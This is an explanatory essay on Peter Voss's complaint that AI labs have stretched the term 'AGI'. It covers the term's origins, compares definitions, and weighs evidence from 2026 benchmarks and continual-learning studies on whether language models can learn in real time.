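# Peter Voss's criticism of how AI labs use the term "AGI"

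## Where did the term "AGI" come from, and what does Voss mean by it?

Peter Voss helped choose the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 2002 as a name for computers that can learn and reason the way people do. He is an engineer and entrepreneur who has spent about thirty years trying to build thinking machines. He says AI companies have abused the term. In a 2026 FindTube interview, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, he described it as "tortured to death" and said that virtually nobody, including the big labs, is actually working on AGI.

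Voss came to AI from business software. He started out as an electronics engineer, set up a company that made industrial electronics, and then turned it into a software firm with an accounting and management package for small and medium-sized businesses. He told InTechnology, an Intel podcast, in March 2024 that the firm grew from a garage to 400 people and a stock market listing. He was proud of the software but thought it dumb, because it gave an error message or crashed when something came up that the programmer hadn't anticipated.

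So he took five years off to study intelligence, including the theory of knowledge, what IQ tests measure, how children learn, and how human minds differ from those of animals. In 2001 he started the first of several AI companies. Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Peter Voss*, lists Adaptive Artificial Intelligence, which he ran from 2002 to 2017, and Smart Action, which he launched in 2008 to automate phone calls. A profile of Voss on Singularity Weblog says an "AGI engine" powered Smart Action's service, which is a looser use of the term than the standard he now applies to others. His present company, Aigo.ai, sold chatbots to call centres but put that business on hold about eighteen months before the 2026 interview to concentrate on AGI.

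Narrow AI means software that solves one problem or one type of problem, such as playing chess. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers first train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This long, expensive stage, called pre-training, gives the model most of its knowledge before anyone uses it. Engineers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. In *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, Voss puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than $100 million and stresses that the finished model is "read-only", meaning that its weights stay the same however many people use it.

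### A title for a book

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant machines that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious. The people who made the term famous began using it five years later and had never seen his paper.

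John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for machines that could think, learn and reason as people do, and he expected quick results. Voss and Mlađan Jovanović, a computer scientist at Singidunum University in Belgrade, write in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that the problem proved far harder and that researchers drifted over the decades into solving one kind of problem at a time. By 2001 several researchers, disappointed with the field, had separately decided that the time was right to return to the original aim, and about ten of them agreed to write a book.

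Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, edited a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative because narrow AI is also real. Accounts agree up to this point. Voss says that he, Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, then brainstormed a replacement and settled on "artificial general intelligence". Voss told Earley Information Science that he liked the double meaning of "general", which means broad as opposed to narrow but also refers to the small "g" that psychologists use for the general intelligence factor in IQ tests. Goertzel recalls that the book came out in 2005, but it is listed as 2007 in the references of Voss and Jovanović.

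Goertzel and Legg mostly leave Voss out of their accounts. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel wrote that he emailed friends for suggestions and that Legg came up with the winning one. He gave a very similar account, also without Voss, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg recalls suggesting to Goertzel that they "just put the word general in the name", and he too leaves Voss out. Goertzel was less sure in 2020, when he told Lex Fridman that either Legg or Voss had proposed the term in a private email discussion. In that interview, excerpted in AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*, he credited both of them with the argument from psychology's "g" and said that maybe each thinks he invented the term.

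These accounts can nearly all be true at once. If Legg wrote the phrase and Voss argued for it on the same email list, both would remember contributing, and Goertzel might well confuse their roles eighteen years later. Voss does seem to have taken part in the discussion, since Goertzel names him among the people he approached for chapters, but his claim to be one of three coiners rests mostly on his own word. If a single member of the 2002 group is to be credited, the evidence favours Legg.

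Voss's complaint depends more on what the group meant by "AGI" than on who came up with the term. He says his definition "aligns with what we had in mind" when they coined it, and there is some support for this. Goertzel (2007) described an AGI as a system able to reflect on itself and "to creatively learn and adapt", which is close to Voss's view. But Legg says he was thinking of a name for a field of study and left it undefined, perhaps mistakenly. Goertzel wanted a community that was neutral about methods, because he thought earlier discussions had tied the goal too closely to particular approaches. He also told MIRI that a main purpose of his early community-building, which began with the book, was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.

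The group wanted to build broadly capable machines that learn, rather than specialised ones, but there is little sign that they shared a specification. The detailed requirements, especially learning in real time, seem to be Voss's own.

### The definition, clause by clause

Voss defines AGI as a computer system that "can learn incrementally, in real time, by itself" and so learns "to reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". He includes discovering new knowledge and solving novel problems among those tasks.

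The opening clause describes how the system learns. "Incrementally" means adding to existing knowledge piece by piece, "in real time" means doing so while in operation, and "by itself" means without engineers assembling a data set and running a new round of training. Voss's model is a person reading a technical paper, who takes in one sentence, asks whether it is new or contradicts something they already know, and may look something up before reading on. This is an unusual requirement for a definition of intelligence. A machine that had learned every existing human skill in one enormous training run, and then stopped learning, would not meet it. One can still defend the clause as a point about ability, because learning an unfamiliar job is itself something that competent people do.

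"Reliably" is vaguer, since Voss gives no error rate. Competent people make mistakes, so he presumably means that the machine should make them about as rarely as they do. His practical worry is supervision, because a machine has not really taken over a job if somebody has to check each answer.

Voss's definition of AGI covers any cognitive task but leaves out bodily skill. He and Jovanović call this the "Helen-Hawking" model, after Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move. Both were plainly intelligent. Voss has in mind desk work, such as that of a researcher, manager or accountant. The system doesn't need all these skills from the outset, since no human has them all either, but it must be able to acquire any of them by "hitting the books". It could therefore qualify without knowing any accountancy, and might fail to qualify despite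 having encyclopaedic knowledge. Voss told InTechnology that people commonly mistake having a lot of knowledge for being intelligent, when the hallmark of intelligence is the ability to learn.

The remaining clause, discovery, is the hardest to define. Most competent people never discover anything new to science, so if the standard is an ordinary office worker, the clause adds little beyond solving unfamiliar problems. It adds much more if the standard is a working scientist, which seems to be what Voss intends. His favourite example is a system that teaches itself to do cancer research at PhD level, and whose owners then make a million copies to work on the disease.

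### The three essentials

Voss declines to define intelligence. He thinks it is a mistake to treat a word like "intelligence" as having an ideal meaning that people must uncover. In his view, a word is worth having if it helps people tell things apart, and its meaning depends on context. (This is slightly at odds with his complaint that others have abused the term "AGI", though he could reply that the term is no longer useful once it stops distinguishing thinking machines from narrow ones.) He instead asks what makes human intelligence so powerful and gives three answers, which he also treats as the essential requirements for AGI.

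- **Real-time learning.** People learn as they go, and from very little. A child who sees one picture of a giraffe can recognise the next giraffe, and by Voss's estimate a child learns language and reasoning from a few million words.
- **Concept formation.** People make general ideas out of particular cases, and then further ideas out of those, without anyone handing them over. Voss thinks that animals form abstractions only at the level of what they perceive, whereas people stack them up until they have notions like honour, marriage and government.
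- **Metacognition.** People monitor and steer their own thinking, and they notice what they don't know. Someone explaining a subject keeps checking how much the listener already knows and whether the last sentence was clear.

Voss's view of metacognition came from a project in South Africa, where he computerised a cognitive ability test whose designers wanted to remove Western cultural bias. He concluded that metacognition is the single most important predictor of general intelligence. In his view, people who automatically pick the right mental technique for a problem tend to be intelligent across the board. He offers no figures for this. He also links metacognition to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slower and supervises.

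In their 2023 paper, Voss and Jovanović give a longer list of twelve requirements, which they call incomplete. They don't group the requirements under the three essentials, but most fit there fairly easily. Memory and problem solving could fit under almost any of the three.

| Essential | Requirements in Voss and Jovanović |
|---|---|
| Real-time learning | Learning objects, actions and sequences autonomously, with their context; doing this incrementally and in an integrated way; learning sequences of actions by imitation, exploration, trial and error or instruction; adapting or unlearning old knowledge; using short-term and long-term memory |
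| Concept formation | Recognising familiar things from partial or similar input; generalising and forming new concepts and analogies; connecting words to concepts and learning language by understanding it; reasoning abstractly, including planning and working out what others think |
| Metacognition | Reasoning about and controlling its own thinking; selecting what to focus on; searching for solutions by rules of thumb |

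### Deep Blue and the new call-centre worker

To separate AGI from narrow AI, Voss asks whose intelligence solved the problem. His standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. IBM's engineers worked out how to combine algorithms to play excellent chess, but the computer could not even play checkers. Voss calls this intelligence "external" because, in his view, it belonged to the engineers. A system with "internal" intelligence would work out for itself how to play chess, then checkers, then how to pack shipping containers. It would acquire its own knowledge and skills and improve through experience, whereas those of a machine built with external intelligence stay relatively fixed until people improve them.

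An LLM like ChatGPT can translate and summarise without a separate program for each task, and Voss grants that ChatGPT has a far broader range than older narrow systems. Breadth, the plain sense of "general", therefore distinguishes his AGI from existing machines much less than it did in 2002, so he has to rely more on how a system learns.

Voss's practical test for AGI is whether a system can learn and carry out a novel task as easily as a human does. His example is a new call-centre employee, who reads the manuals, listens to some calls, gets a few instructions and starts answering the phone, looking up unfamiliar questions or asking a supervisor. Voss expects an AGI to need less onboarding than a person, and he wants the same to hold for accounting, administration or sales support. Call-centre work is a natural example for him because he has sold call-centre automation for years, with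 the retailer 1-800-Flowers among his customers.

The test is attractive because people could run it without first agreeing on what intelligence is. It bears directly on learning in real time and on one part of metacognition, knowing one's limits. It has little to do with discovering new knowledge, so a system could pass and still fall short of the full definition. As Voss states it, the test also leaves unclear what to conclude about a system that handles the calls well with the manual in front of it but retains nothing after the shift.

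## What does Voss say the labs have done to the term, and is he right?

Voss accuses the AI labs of taking "AGI", a term for machines that learn, and applying it to whatever they are building. He is right that they use it loosely. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, and neither defined it. His criticism is weaker if he means that the labs spoiled a settled meaning, because even the people who made the term popular never agreed on one.

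### How the complaint developed

In 2023 Voss's main objection was that hardly anyone was actually working on AGI, not that the labs were overclaiming. Voss and Jovanović wrote that August that several large projects, most notably DeepMind, had "nominally been working on AGI". They proposed checking whether a piece of research carries out an identifiable step in a detailed plan for reaching AGI. In their view, very little AI research did, and research on generative AI did not. A month later, in *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), they wrote that the projects behind AlphaZero, ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion neither had a clear path to AGI nor claimed to have one.

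Voss was complaining about the term by 27 November 2024, when he published *The 7 Deadly Sins of AGI Design* on Substack. The software company OpenLink has a summary of the piece on its website, which may not use his exact words. The summary opens with the claim that the term "has been distorted" and adds that real AGI should learn like a smart college graduate. The seven sins are mistakes of engineering and theory, such as training a model once and then freezing it, or preferring a lot of data to good data, and none of them concerns how labs define AGI.

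In the 2026 FindTube interview, Voss said the term had been "tortured to death" and called the abuse "really quite annoying". He named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and paraphrased him as saying that AGI would come soon but was not a big deal. He also complained that people had started talking about superintelligence instead. One of the interviewers later used the word "bastardized" and mentioned that Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed AGI was already here. Voss responded by recounting the history of the term.

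Voss doesn't discuss the wording of OpenAI's charter in either paper or in the interview, and OpenLink's summaries of the essay don't mention it. He doesn't analyze any other lab's definition either. His stated complaint is about how executives talk, and he doesn't address whether the labs' written definitions also corrupt the original.

### Comparing the definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, took a different approach with a framework called "Levels of AGI". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the framework separates the breadth of a system's capabilities from its level of performance. The levels of performance are "no AI", "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman".

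OpenAI and Microsoft were considering defining AGI as $100 billion in profits, according to a report by the news site The Information. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, cites the report and calls the definition absurd in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, because by that standard Apple's iPhone would have achieved AGI long ago.

| Definition | Breadth | Level of performance | Is learning required? |
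|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | Rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed | Yes, it can acquire general knowledge |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | A variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts | Not stated | Yes, it learns to solve problems that are new to it |
| Voss | Any cognitive task | Matches a competent human, reliably | Yes, incrementally, in real time and by itself |
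| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's levels, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Graded, up to superhuman | Yes, learning new skills is among the abilities |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's reported threshold | Not stated | $100 billion in profits | Not stated |

The charter's definition requires less breadth than Voss's but better performance, and it doesn't mention learning. A machine that outperformed people at two-thirds of all paid work but couldn't learn the rest would be AGI under the charter but not under Voss's definition. A machine that could learn any desk job and do it exactly as well as a competent employee would meet Voss's definition but arguably not the charter's, because it wouldn't outperform people. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, which Voss's definition leaves out. It is hard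 to call either definition a watered-down version of the other.

The criticism that OpenAI's charter doesn't require learning is stronger. Marcus points out that somebody could replace every human job with a separate specialised system. That would have enormous economic effects, but every system would be narrow AI, which the 2002 group wanted to get away from. OpenAI could reply that most jobs involve learning, so a system that couldn't learn wouldn't outperform people for long. That seems plausible, but it leaves open how the system has to learn. A company could retrain its model every few months and still satisfy the charter, whereas Voss would disqualify the model for needing to be retrained.

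Marcus describes this as "mission creep" since February 2023, when OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". He has the order wrong, because OpenAI's charter is about five years older than that description. OpenAI seems to have used an economic definition and a cognitive one side by side, which is sloppy but isn't a retreat from a stricter standard.

The profit threshold makes more sense as a contract term than as an account of intelligence. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, explains that under the companies' agreement Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, would face restrictions on its access to OpenAI's future technology once OpenAI's nonprofit board declared AGI. Lawyers in that position would understandably want a number that an accountant could check. The threshold is still the clearest case of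 what Voss complains about, since it defines AGI without any reference to what the machine can do.

The accusation doesn't fit Google DeepMind well. Its 2023 framework includes learning new skills among the abilities of a general system, although it doesn't require the learning to happen in real time, as Voss does. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, defines AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", which is at least as broad as Voss's definition. Voss told FindTube that Hassabis, Altman and the other big labs have all acknowledged that incremental learning is essential for AGI. If so, they agree with him about much of what the term should mean, and his main disagreement with them is over whether their systems can achieve AGI.

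Voss's definition also departs from the oldest one, Gubrud's, which included factory and military work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with it. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer. Voss leaves out the body on principle, but he and Jovanović arrive at a similar definition, an AGI that works through a screen, keyboard and mouse.

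### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Voss has a much stronger case against what executives say in public. On 5 January 2025 Bloomberg published an interview in which Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". OpenAI had a five-level scale for AI progress, and Altman said you could find people who would call each level AGI. The next day he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". The Substack newsletter enlightenedspectator, which recounts both statements, points out that he didn't specify which earlier definition he meant. He could hold both views, but only by picking one of the term's meanings and naming it.

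That summer Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", according to Goldman. He has also suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society, as reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. This is close to the attitude that annoyed Voss. Voss expects AGI, as he defines it, to automate most of what people now do for a living, so it would be strange to say that it had arrived with little effect.

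OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes The New Stack's report of the press briefing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, conceded there that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

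Brockman was less guarded in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), which Ben Thompson published in his newsletter Stratechery the next day. "For me personally, I do think we're there," Brockman said. Huang followed with "AGI has arrived." A week later, the AGI Society, which is connected with the annual AGI conference that Goertzel helped establish, said that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

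Journalists supplied the missing definition. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) told VentureBeat's readers that AGI was OpenAI's long-sought goal and quoted the charter. That was natural, but the vagueness matters because a reader would come away thinking that OpenAI had announced a machine that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, when its president had described a feeling about an era. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become.

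Astra's test results are impressive, and a person could reasonably argue from them that it meets some definition of AGI. Brockman and Huang didn't make that argument. Nobody can check the claim without a stated definition, so Voss's complaint is fair here.

### Was there a meaning to distort?

Anyone who says a term has lost its meaning needs to show that it had one. Marcus believes the definition of AGI has been reasonably clear for a long time. In May 2023, after talking to Goertzel and Legg, he proposed using "AGI" for any intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He reports that both approved the definition and that Voss "was also ok with that definition".

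This helps Voss because it suggests that the three men he names as coiners of the term could accept a common formula, and that the formula was about the mind rather than the economy. But the formula doesn't mention learning, in real time or otherwise. Voss could reply that nobody is truly flexible or resourceful without being able to learn, and that he can accept a short formula without thinking it complete. Still, if real-time learning is what separates AGI from everything the labs have built, it is odd to be content with a definition that leaves it out. His own papers also leave learning out of the definition. In *Concepts is All You Need*, he and Jovanović say they expect an AGI to perform any cognitive task, especially novel ones, at a level comparable to a human being, and they infer from this that it must be able to learn.

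Other members of the early AGI community share some of his objections. After GPT-5 launched in August 2025, Goertzel said it was nowhere near true AGI and listed continuous learning among the things it lacked. Joscha Bach says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the entire internet.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He tells Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, so "we got AGI when we started to have language". Marcus regards this as redefining the term to claim success. But the 2002 group chose "general" as a contrast to "narrow", and on that contrast alone Agüera y Arcas has a decent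 claim to be following the original usage. To exclude ChatGPT, Voss needs the further requirements about how a system learns.

People who agree that the labs changed the meaning of AGI disagree about what it meant before. In a question-and-answer piece, Emory University (2025) makes almost the same accusation as Voss, that some major labs have redefined AGI to mean matching or beating expert humans at specific tasks. But in that piece, the traditional meaning is a science-fiction machine that seems to have free will, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Skynet in the *Terminator* films, whereas Voss's AGI is more like a diligent call-centre trainee.

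*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) calls the topic "highly contested" and warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which people share a term and wrongly assume they share a goal. The paper objects to people ignoring the disagreement, not to contested ideas as such. This criticism applies to Brockman, who used the word without choosing a meaning, and less severely to Voss, who states his meaning but presents it as what the group had in mind. But Legg says he left the term undefined, and the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book sets no human standard of performance.

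Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that the term was once useful but no longer is, and her explanation doesn't require anyone to have abused it. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. From far away, people could point towards it and be understood, even if one meant economic output and another meant human-like learning. She thinks today's systems are inside the cloud. Their abilities are very uneven, so they meet some definitions and fall well short of others, and two people who hear the same sentence about AGI imagine quite different machines. This explains much of what Voss attributes to abuse. The charter was no clearer in 2018 than it is now, but its vagueness mattered little when no machine came close to AGI.

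Toner would prefer that people name the specific milestone they care about. One of her suggestions, "AI that is as adaptable as humans", is very close to what Voss wants "AGI" to mean.

It would also fit his view that words have uses and no ideal meaning. On that view, he can't say that the labs have got the meaning of AGI wrong, but he can say that they have made the word less useful for telling things apart. The charter's definition is respectable by that standard, since a government worried about unemployment has good reason to ask when machines will outperform people at most paid work. The profit threshold may have been useful to two companies, but it is useless to everyone else. Brockman's "spiritual concept" is the worst of the three because nobody could use it to decide that a machine isn't AGI. Voss's definition does allow such decisions, and it is useful to anyone considering a machine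 in place of a new employee. That gives him a reason to recommend his definition, but no special right to the word.

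## Why does Voss say language models cannot become AGI, and does the evidence bear him out?

Voss thinks the basic design of LLMs prevents them from becoming AGI in his sense of the term. The evidence as of 2026 supports him on two points. Current models are still unreliable at demanding work, and nobody has a good way to make them keep learning by updating their weights. But he goes too far when he calls such learning impossible, and AI systems have already met one of his hardest requirements, discovering new knowledge, at least in mathematics.

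### The argument from the letters "GPT"

Voss builds his case on the name "GPT", which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".

"Generative" means the model composes a new answer each time from patterns in its training data. That data mixes good material with bad, and Voss says the model can't distinguish between them or detect when it lacks information. It therefore produces made-up claims, and a person has to check its work.

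"Pre-trained" refers to the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model.

Most LLMs are transformers, a network design that engineers train by backpropagation. After the model makes a prediction, the training program measures the error, works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. Voss says this inherently requires batch training, in which engineers gather a large set of examples and process them in bulk. A model that learns this way couldn't read one sentence, update its weights and then read the next.

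That last step is too strong, because backpropagation also works on one example at a time. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained their models that way. The real difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many things in the same weights, so learning something new can damage what it learned before. Mixing many kinds of example helps to prevent this. Voss's argument therefore depends on whether anyone can control forgetting.

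Voss considers three repairs and rejects them all. Engineers can put new information into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Voss objects that the model doesn't properly integrate this material, can't reliably find things in it, and becomes slow and expensive as the amount grows. Engineers can also use retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the context. He thinks this has the same inaccuracies, and neither method permanently updates the core model. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new material, does change the weights but risks catastrophic forgetting. Voss says that once a company has added all these repairs, it is often unclear how much of the work the LLM is still doing.

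### Eight steps at 95%

Voss also argues that small error rates ruin long jobs. A customer-support system might have to question the customer, apply the company's rules and update several records. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting eight steps right is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

Something would go wrong for about a third of customers. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed success rate per step. At 99% per step, all eight steps would succeed about 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92), so the failure rate drops from 34% to 8%. Longer jobs would still fail often, because a hundred steps at 99% would all succeed only about 37% of the time.

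The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The first assumption is doubtful, since a few difficult customers may cause most of the mistakes. If so, more than 66% of conversations would finish without an error. The second assumption matters more. A system that caught and fixed half its errors would in effect be 97.5% accurate per step, and would complete about 82% of the eight-step jobs. People often correct themselves this way, as when a clerk mistypes a figure, sees that the total looks wrong and goes back. So the calculation isn't really a separate argument against LLMs, because it depends on whether they can detect their own mistakes, which is part of what Voss calls metacognition.

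His practical worry still seems reasonable given recent scores. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Benchmark designers choose hard tasks, so these figures don't measure the failure rate in an ordinary office, but they make it hard to argue that a company could leave the model unsupervised on work of that difficulty.

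### 20 watts and a few million words

In the 2026 interview on FindTube, Voss said that the brain uses "20 watts, not 20 gigawatt", a billionfold difference. But he is comparing one brain with data centres that serve many people, and 20 gigawatts shared among a billion users would be 20 watts each.

A fairer comparison would give a person and a machine the same task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has figures for this, because both people and Astra had to learn unfamiliar computer games. At ordinary electricity prices, a participant's brain used about 0.067 cents' worth of energy per game. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the whole set, which would be $188 per game even if the set had contained a hundred games. That price covers much more than electricity, so the energy gap must be smaller than the dollar gap, though it is probably still very large. Astra also cost much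 more than the participants' fees, which were about $12.78 per game before bonuses.

Voss therefore has a point about efficiency, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't become AGI, because his definition sets no limit on energy use.

His comparison of a child's few million words with an LLM's few trillion is more relevant. But the child also has years of sight, sound and touch, and a brain shaped by evolution. The LLM learns subjects the child doesn't, such as tax law and organic chemistry, and much of the extra text is needed for that breadth. It is more useful to ask how much experience a model needs to learn something new after pre-training, which depends heavily on whether it learns in context or by updating its weights.

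### Is lasting learning impossible?

Voss has become more certain over time. In 2023, Voss and Jovanović called it "extremely unlikely" that LLMs would grow into AGI with relatively minor enhancements. In the 2026 interview, Voss said it was "impossible" for models that rely on backpropagation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to learn incrementally, and cited a paper he had co-written that reviewed over 200 attempts.

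The paper is *Towards Incremental Learning in Large Language Models*, by Jovanovic and Voss (2024). It covers four families of methods:

- **Continual learning** trains a model on one task after another while protecting what it already knows, for instance by replaying old examples or limiting changes to important weights.
- **Meta-learning** trains a model to pick up new tasks from a few examples.
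- **Parameter-efficient learning** adjusts a small share of the weights, or a small add-on, and leaves the rest alone.
- **Mixture-of-experts learning** sends different tasks to different parts of a network, and engineers can add parts for new tasks.

Jovanovic and Voss found that many of these methods don't update the core model and that none updates it incrementally in real time. That may well have been a fair description of the field, but it doesn't show that such updating is impossible. In their conclusion, they describe it as an open problem and anticipate "foundational advancements". In one table, they even rate several methods "high" for real-time adaptability, meaning that the methods adapt promptly to unseen data or tasks, which fits poorly with the main finding. The number 200 is also misleading, because the roughly 200 works the paper cites include general background, such as the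 original transformer paper and a survey on autonomous driving.

Even 200 genuine failures would show only that the problem is hard. The 2026 experiments suggest that it is, but that the amount of forgetting depends greatly on the method.

O'Neill and colleagues ran a test very close to what Voss has in mind. They wrote twenty invented facts into the weights of small Qwen3 models, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder. When the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model afterwards answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When the training used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. On a second set of facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

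This is a problem for anyone who wants to sell a model that learns on the job. Twenty facts is a morning's training for a new employee, yet even with the better method, the model forgot more than half of what it was taught. That method also lowered the model's average on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from 81% to 62%. But the forgotten facts weren't simply erased. When a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept about 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the statement of that fact. It often answered with the newest fact instead, as though the latest training had interfered.

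Another experiment had more success. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a compressed model, which stores each weight as a rounded number. The method writes new knowledge into the small interval that rounding leaves unused, so the original file remains recoverable. An 8-billion-weight model learned six tasks in sequence and kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier one, though the paper says the method does not eliminate forgetting. This required rehearsal, which mixes material from the old tasks into the training for each new one. The model also became worse at learning. In one run, its initial score on a new task fell from 0.76 at the start of the sequence to 0.38 at the end.

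Voss could fairly reply that a system that has to retrain on samples of its old data whenever it learns something new falls far short of a person learning from a technical paper. Still, both experiments produced some lasting learning with backpropagation. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes methods that update a model's weights while it is in use, so a transformer doesn't have to be read-only. The paper reports that reinforcement learning, which Voss names as part of the obstacle, tends to cause less forgetting than conventional training on ready-made examples. Voss could defend calling continual learning in these models unsolved, but not calling it impossible.

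Voss says the labs have conceded half of his argument by acknowledging that real-time learning is essential for AGI, but he gives no quotations or dates. Meta's researchers do work on the problem, and Hou and colleagues, whose affiliations include Alibaba, say that the path to AGI requires agents that keep improving after deployment. But when Greg Brockman said "we're there", he didn't claim that Astra learns in this way, so it is hard to see how he could consider such learning essential. Voss also says the labs know that LLMs can never learn this way, and he offers no evidence for that.

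### Games, theorems and office work

The best evidence against Voss on novel tasks is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to what Voss wants.

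Earlier in 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apparently, much of what had looked like an inability to learn was the loss of working memory from one move to the next.

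Astra also learned quickly. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra's result weakens Voss's claim that LLMs need huge amounts of data to learn anything new, at least for learning within a single game.

The games are also relevant to concept formation. Without being given the rules, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record how objects behaved and in what order to move them. These concepts are modest compared with Voss's examples of honour and government, but they are general ideas that the model drew from particular cases.

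ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most jobs. Players can also learn what a button does by pressing it a few times, but a customer-service worker usually can't test a refund button that way.

Voss's requirement for discovery is now within reach. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering a network with loops so that every link belongs to exactly two. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says that Astra had also helped to solve long-standing open problems. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. As the AGI Society points out, that result doesn't count as Astra's own discovery, because Astra only formalised and verified the proof.

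OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The people who set the problems already know the answers, so the score is evidence that Astra can solve hard problems, but not that it can discover new mathematics.

Voss treats the "generative" part of GPT as a defect because the model makes things up. This has turned out to be much less of a handicap in mathematics, where a researcher or a program can check proposed proofs and discard the bad ones. In cancer research, his favourite example, checking an idea may take years of experiments, so success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over.

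The evidence supports Voss better on practical work. Besides the middling scores for computer use and automation, Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through a text command line, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test for AI agents, according to OpenAI's figures in the AGI Society report. These scores don't compare Astra with a competent employee, so they don't show how well it would do in accounting or sales support. But Voss's definition requires reliability on any cognitive task, and a model that scores below 60% on such tests hasn't shown that.

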